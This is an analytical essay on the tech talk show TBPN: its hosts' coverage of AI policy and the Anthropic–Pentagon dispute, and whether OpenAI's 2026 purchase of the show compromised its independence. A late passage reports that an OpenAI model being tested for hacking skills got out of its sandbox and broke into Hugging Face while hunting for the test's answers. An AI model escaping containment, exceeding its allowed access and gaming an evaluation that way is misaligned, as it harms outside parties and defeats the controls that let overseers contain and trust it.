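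Hays was noticeably tougher when the hosts discussed government money earlier that month. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had used the word "backstop" about federal support and then withdrawn it, and Altman had written that the company didn't want government guarantees for its data centres. On TBPN's show of November 7, 2025, Hays said this position seemed to conflict with a letter OpenAI had sent a week before, recommending federal loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity. He warned that guaranteed loans for data centres, whose chips lose value quickly, could encourage companies to build too many.

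Coogan was more relaxed. "I don't have a problem with asking the government for a handout," he said, because executives owe it to their shareholders to ask. He would prefer a freer market, but thought a company should play "the game on the field". This practical business view is far from the free-market principle in Andreessen's manifesto. It explains why a company lobbies, but doesn't address whether taxpayers should agree. Hays came closer to that question in his warning.

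TBPN continued to cover policy in 2026. On June 1 it spent about 13 minutes on Senator Bernie Sanders's wish for a public stake in AI, and in July TBPN's *Apple Sues OpenAI, Experts Sign Another AI Warning Letter* (2026) covered a call by more than 200 AI researchers for governments to prepare for AI's economic impact. So the hosts do discuss policy when it affects the technology business. None of these segments dealt with state AI laws or with federal pre-emption, which would let Congress override them, so they show little about what Coogan and Hays think of the rules that safety advocates propose.

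### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known safety-minded lab, meaning a company that presents reducing AI risk as central to its purpose. Before OpenAI bought TBPN, Anthropic's biggest test on the show was a dispute about military use of its models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* explains that the company's contract originally bound the Pentagon to Anthropic's usage policy. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use the models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic wanted a guarantee that they would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill with no human in the loop. The Pentagon refused. According to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026), it gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February, which the company rejected. President Trump then ordered federal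 agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

TBPN spent almost 39 minutes on the affair on March 2. Coogan began with an analogy in which he ran Ford. If the army wanted ordinary trucks, he would sell them as he would to anyone. Armour would need a new contract, because it would make the trucks heavier and put families off buying them. If the army drove an unarmoured truck into battle, he should warn it of the danger, "but if they do it, then it's kind of on them". He concluded that companies should have very little say in how the government uses their products.

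Coogan was fair to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on one point. Amodei had said that the models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Coogan called this bad salesmanship but responsible. He thought the government should judge for itself when the models became good enough. Judging reliability addresses the problem of weapons that don't work, but not surveillance, which people may object to more strongly the better it works. On surveillance, Coogan relied on the law and read out the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He admitted it was unclear whether analysing public information counts as surveillance, which left much of the problem unsolved.

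Because the United States had gone to war with Iran that weekend, Hays could see why officials had been in a hurry and why they were alarmed when Amodei was in a meeting and wouldn't take a call 13 minutes after the deadline. He imagined them thinking, "We can't count on this provider." Earlier, when Coogan read out Trump's order, Hays had interjected, "We don't negotiate with terrorists," apparently as a joke. TBPN kept the remark in its half-hour cut of the show.

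The best challenge came from a colleague, Tyler Cosgrove. Hays had said that Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Cosgrove pointed out that, according to the reporting, an Anthropic employee had only asked the defence contractor Palantir about Claude's role, and that it was unfair to treat this as the company's position. But he also thought it odd that Amodei, who had repeatedly asked for government regulation, was now defying the government. Coogan agreed, and said that Anthropic should campaign for new laws. The two positions conflict less than they supposed, since a person can want Congress to regulate AI without wanting to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers.

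Coogan then compared AI with nuclear weapons. Amodei reportedly gives employees *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history in which the government takes control of what the scientists built. Coogan wondered whether it was a cautionary tale, because no bombs had fallen since the 1940s. He said that private contractors build the missiles, the government controls the warheads, and "it feels like it worked out". He didn't consider how much of that was luck, or that nobody expects a warhead to pursue aims of its own. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the earlier one between Claude and a truck, which implies that Anthropic is being fussy, because people who build something like a bomb have good reason to ask what the buyer plans to do with it.

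Most of the other views presented in the segment favored the government. Hays read at length from a post in which Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells weapons to the Pentagon, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He also played a clip, shared by Sacks, of Andreessen describing his horror when Biden officials told him that the government would control AI completely, as it had once controlled nuclear physics. Coogan had praised the nuclear arrangement a few minutes earlier, but neither host mentioned the conflict. The analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that government pressure on Anthropic was to be expected, joined later for half an hour. Nobody from Anthropic appeared as a guest, so viewers heard Amodei's case through quotations from his CBS interview.

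The hosts were less comfortable with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's plan, announced on X, to punish Anthropic by labeling it a supply-chain risk, which would bar contractors from using its products on government work. Coogan noted that the label had previously gone to foreign companies such as Huawei, and thought many people would be upset if Anthropic received it before the Chinese drone maker DJI. He doubted that Anthropic would get the label and quoted Kalshi's odds of 42%. The Pentagon later issued the designation, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

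Coogan also put the quarrel in commercial terms, calling it "a bump in the road" because the $200 million contract was worth about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $10 billion. But Anthropic had risked a government blacklisting, which could cost it far more than the contract, to keep two restrictions on how its product was used. Coogan could have treated that as at least some evidence that the company meant what it said about safety.

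## Did OpenAI's purchase change the show?

Coogan and Hays announced OpenAI's purchase of TBPN on their April 2, 2026 broadcast, a month after they discussed the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, whose biggest competitor is OpenAI. According to Michigan Public, Hays remarked that April Fools' Day was 364 days away, and Coogan read out OpenAI's blog post and told viewers, "This is real." Shontell writes that some OpenAI employees reportedly thought the news was a joke.

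### The deal and the hosts' second job

OpenAI and TBPN did not disclose the price. The Financial Times put it in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and Television Academy later cited a reported range of $100 million to $125 million. By either estimate, OpenAI paid at least 20 times the show's 2025 revenue of about $5 million. That is a high price for a talk show, though very small next to the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*.

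OpenAI could therefore afford to do without the show's income. Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that TBPN would wind down its advertising business. That would end one conflict of interest, because the hosts would no longer cover companies that sponsor them, but it would also leave OpenAI as their only source of money. At the time of the sale, their sponsors included Google's Gemini division, according to The Next Web (2026). Because they had a few dozen sponsors, the hosts could offend one and still cover their costs.

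TBPN joined OpenAI's strategy organisation, where it reports to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Coogan and Hays also took on a second job helping OpenAI improve how it presents AI to the world. Fidji Simo, the executive who championed the purchase, told staff that she couldn't wait to use the hosts' talent for this "outside of the show". Abram Brown, writing in The Information, called them "in-house marketing strategists" and imagined them coaching Altman before his next late-night television appearance. OpenAI's chief communications officer had left earlier in the year, and nobody had replaced her. Shontell thought OpenAI might have bought TBPN mainly to hire the hosts.

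The second job, helping OpenAI with publicity, seems more compromising than the change of owner. Many journalists work for rich proprietors, but few also help them with publicity. If Coogan advises OpenAI on how to announce a product, he can hardly tell viewers afterward that the announcement was misleading. He may also learn things about the company that he isn't free to repeat.

Before the sale, Hays told Black, "I can't imagine any acquisition scenario that doesn't make the content worse." At the time, the hosts had met with most of the big television networks and had no plans to sell. Hays had told Brown in 2025 that they could probably raise $15 million from investors within an hour, and that "it would destroy us".

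Abruscato, the show's president, explained the change of mind to the Television Academy in June. The team wanted to broadcast from Davos, tour colleges and hold its own big conference, but ten people couldn't pay for all of that without outside capital. Hays gave a different reason in the statement OpenAI published with the announcement. He praised Altman's team for its openness to feedback and said that "moving from commentary to real impact" on how people understand AI mattered a great deal to him and Coogan. Wanting that kind of impact means they have partly stopped being commentators. Coogan called the sale a "full circle moment" because Altman had funded his first company in 2013, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN* (2026).

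### A "constructive conversation"

Simo wrote that OpenAI had a responsibility to help create room for "a real, constructive conversation about the changes AI creates". Public distrust of AI also gave the company a reason to want that conversation. An NBC News poll in March had found that most American voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and Altman had recently admitted that he had misjudged how much people distrusted the technology.

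But TBPN is an odd way to win over voters, because the founders and investors who watch it mostly like AI already. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told NPR that OpenAI was trying to control the conversation among industry insiders. That explanation makes more sense, because TBPN's viewers decide which company's models to build on and which lab to work for, and OpenAI competes hard for those customers and employees.

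Lehane said in Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) that OpenAI would provide the resources for the hosts to reach many more people. But the audience figure Abruscato gave in June was no higher than the one The Next Web reported at the time of the sale. Growth may take longer than two months, and Abruscato may have been quoting an old number.

Simo wanted "builders and people using the technology at the center" of the conversation. A call-centre worker who loses a job to AI may be neither a builder nor a user. Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that nobody should build a superhuman machine has little to offer a conversation that must be constructive in this sense.

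### What the contract forbids

OpenAI promised in its contract with TBPN to respect the show's editorial independence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, quoted the terms in *OpenAI #16*. TBPN keeps full control of its programming, guests and production schedule, and decides where else the hosts appear and what they say there. OpenAI may not direct the editorial calendar, influence bookings or topics, or control the show's planning documents. It also may not discontinue, rebrand or materially alter the show, and it gets no rights to the hosts' likenesses. TBPN will continue to host a broad range of voices.

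These are strong terms. If Lehane called the studio to get a guest cancelled, he would be breaking the contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argued that no outlet can be independent while it reports to a company's communications chief, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff at any time. The terms answer part of that complaint, since replacing Coogan and Hays would surely count as materially altering TBPN. But the published terms provide for no outside referee, so a host who felt pressure would have to complain to his own employer or go public.

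The hosts have an interest in OpenAI's success that no contract could remove. They work for the company and help with its publicity. Neither side has disclosed whether OpenAI paid them partly in shares, but if it did, their wealth also depends on the company. Even without instructions, an employee in that position may find a story that embarrasses the company a little less interesting than before, and may not notice the change.

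Coogan's defence doesn't address this. "We can say whatever we want because we're live," he said on the day of the sale, adding that the hosts didn't need to clear anything with anyone. A live broadcast makes it hard for an owner to cut a remark before viewers hear it, but it doesn't protect the hosts from consequences afterwards. The hosts also choose their subjects in advance. Coogan told the Television Academy that the team spends the two hours before each show sorting the day's stories and preparing analysis, and that is when they would drop a story without viewers noticing.

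Altman wrote on X that TBPN was his favourite tech show and that he didn't "expect them to go any easier on us". He added that he would help by making the occasional stupid decision. But the hosts had already been easy on OpenAI, most obviously over advertising in ChatGPT, so they could meet his expectation without being tough on the company.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, made the same point in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He disliked the idea of a media company answering to Lehane, whom he called by the nickname "master of the dark arts", but added, "not that TBPN was ever particularly critical in the past though". Defector asked more rudely, "What good is independence to a hype man?" If the show had little independence to lose, the sale did less damage than its other critics feared.

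Mowshowitz, another of those critics, thought the contract's wording was right but didn't believe it, and wrote that a media company reporting to Lehane "is already dead". He holds himself to a stricter rule, and turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic that he considered obviously fantastic so that readers wouldn't suspect him of bias. But his prediction relies heavily on his low opinion of Altman, and he made it within days of the sale, before the new arrangement had much of a record.

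Lehane made the best argument for the deal, telling Semafor that the more independent the show is, and is seen to be, "the more effective it's going to be". OpenAI would therefore hurt itself by interfering. O'Mara, who doesn't admire the deal, agrees about the incentive. She called ownership a "double edged sword", because an audience that sees a programme as a company's mouthpiece may stop taking it seriously.

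But Lehane values the show's independence because it leads viewers to trust the show, and that trust benefits OpenAI when the show makes AI look good. If the hosts spent a month attacking OpenAI's safety record, viewers would trust them more, but OpenAI would get nothing for its money. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, doubted that the purchase made sense even on Lehane's terms. He argued that a company should not buy an independent outlet that already does things the company likes, because the purchase would damage the outlet's credibility.

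### The show since April

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, suggested that TBPN invite him on the show if it wanted to prove its independence from Lehane. The interview would have been easy to arrange, but it would have annoyed people at the top of OpenAI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter regulation of AI. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Brockman has since decided not to pay the rest.

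In a sample of ten broadcasts between July 29 and August 13, the titles named about 50 guests, according to the show's notes and StationLM's *Anthropic*, a page that lists podcast episodes mentioning the company. Neither Bores nor any other prominent supporter of AI regulation was among them. Verdon, the e/acc founder, was a guest on July 30, though he may have come to talk about his hardware company. Two weeks of episodes also can't show whom the hosts invited during the rest of the year.

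None of the 50 was a current leader of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The closest was Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI with Elon Musk but had already left. This could easily be chance, since leaders of rival labs had never appeared every fortnight. But on the day of the sale, Axios asked whether competitors would keep giving interviews, and a chief executive with a product to launch may not want to discuss it with two people who now advise OpenAI on marketing. In June, Abruscato hoped to get the chief executives of all seven of the biggest technology companies on the show, but only Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had appeared. The other five included the heads of Google and Tesla, who both run AI businesses that compete with OpenAI.

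OpenAI's smaller competitors and their allies kept appearing on TBPN after the purchase. On *Robot Bans, Zuck Op-Ed, eBay Settles* (2026), broadcast on July 29, the founder of the start-up Weave announced that he had raised $13.5 million for software that sends each prompt to a suitable model, so that engineers don't waste money on the most expensive ones, some of which OpenAI sells. In the same episode the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal worried that within a year one or two AI companies might be so far ahead that nobody else could compete. OpenAI would probably be one of those companies, and Weisenthal called the prospect "deeply uncomfortable".

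The most direct test came in July, when one of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6's hacking skills inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from the outside world. The model got out and broke into the site while looking for the test's answers. An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report. Brockman dodged reporters' questions about it at a round table on July 23, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

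Coogan and Hays didn't hide the story. It led the half-hour cut of that day's show, TBPN's *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science’s Golden Age* (2026), although the title didn't say whose agents they were. When OpenAI released more details in August, the hosts opened with them and discussed them for about eight and a half minutes, according to the timings in the TBPN episode notes. The title of that half-hour cut did name OpenAI. The next day, they spent almost exactly as long on OpenAI's first consumer device.

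TBPN led with the hack, which is better than Mowshowitz's "already dead" would suggest. A company newsletter would have led with something else. But everyone in the industry was talking about the hack, and TBPN would have looked ridiculous leaving it out. A harder test is whether the hosts pressed OpenAI on how its model got out and why the sandbox failed. They probably have better access to Brockman than the reporters he avoided, and could serve viewers well by asking him.

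The show's other headlines about its owner were mixed. In early August they included "Apple Escalates OpenAI Suit" and "Astra Ends Math", the latter for a broadcast about an OpenAI model that had solved ten open problems. The math headline is a boast, but the results were real news, and TBPN's hosts have always liked a big headline. They also don't seem to have become hostile to Anthropic. According to StationLM's automated summary of an August 11 episode, the show treated Amodei's essays as credible because his earlier predictions came true. Such summaries are weak evidence (others on the same page give the wrong year for company earnings), but this one doesn't suggest a campaign against a competitor.

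Little else about the programme had changed by August. The hosts still went live every weekday, called their studio the temple of technology and read advertisements. On July 29 Coogan broke off to promote Ramp, Cisco and Console, and the notes for TBPN's *More Details on OpenAI-Hugging Face, SpaceX SPV Investors Get Rugged*, from August 6, list at least seven sponsors. One was the design software company Figma, whose co-founder Dylan Field was a guest that day. The hosts may have been working through year-long contracts they had signed before the sale. While the advertisements continued, they had conflicts of interest involving their sponsors as well as OpenAI.

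A passage from the July 29 transcript shows how hard it is to detect any bias toward OpenAI. The hosts were discussing why American companies had objected to restrictions on Chinese language models but not to a ban on Chinese humanoid robots. Coogan explained that many companies could cut the cost of running AI by 80% with the Chinese models. He made this argument clearly and without complaint, even though OpenAI loses customers to those models.

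A few minutes later, Coogan said he admired Musk's rockets and electric cars because America might not have had them without him, and hoped he would concentrate on robots for the same reason. He found xAI's chatbot, Grok, "less inspiring". If Grok disappeared, he said, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would still compete to answer people's questions. He may well be right, and he could have said the same a year earlier. But he was now an OpenAI employee telling an audience of investors and engineers that they could do without a competitor's product, and he didn't mention his employer's interest.
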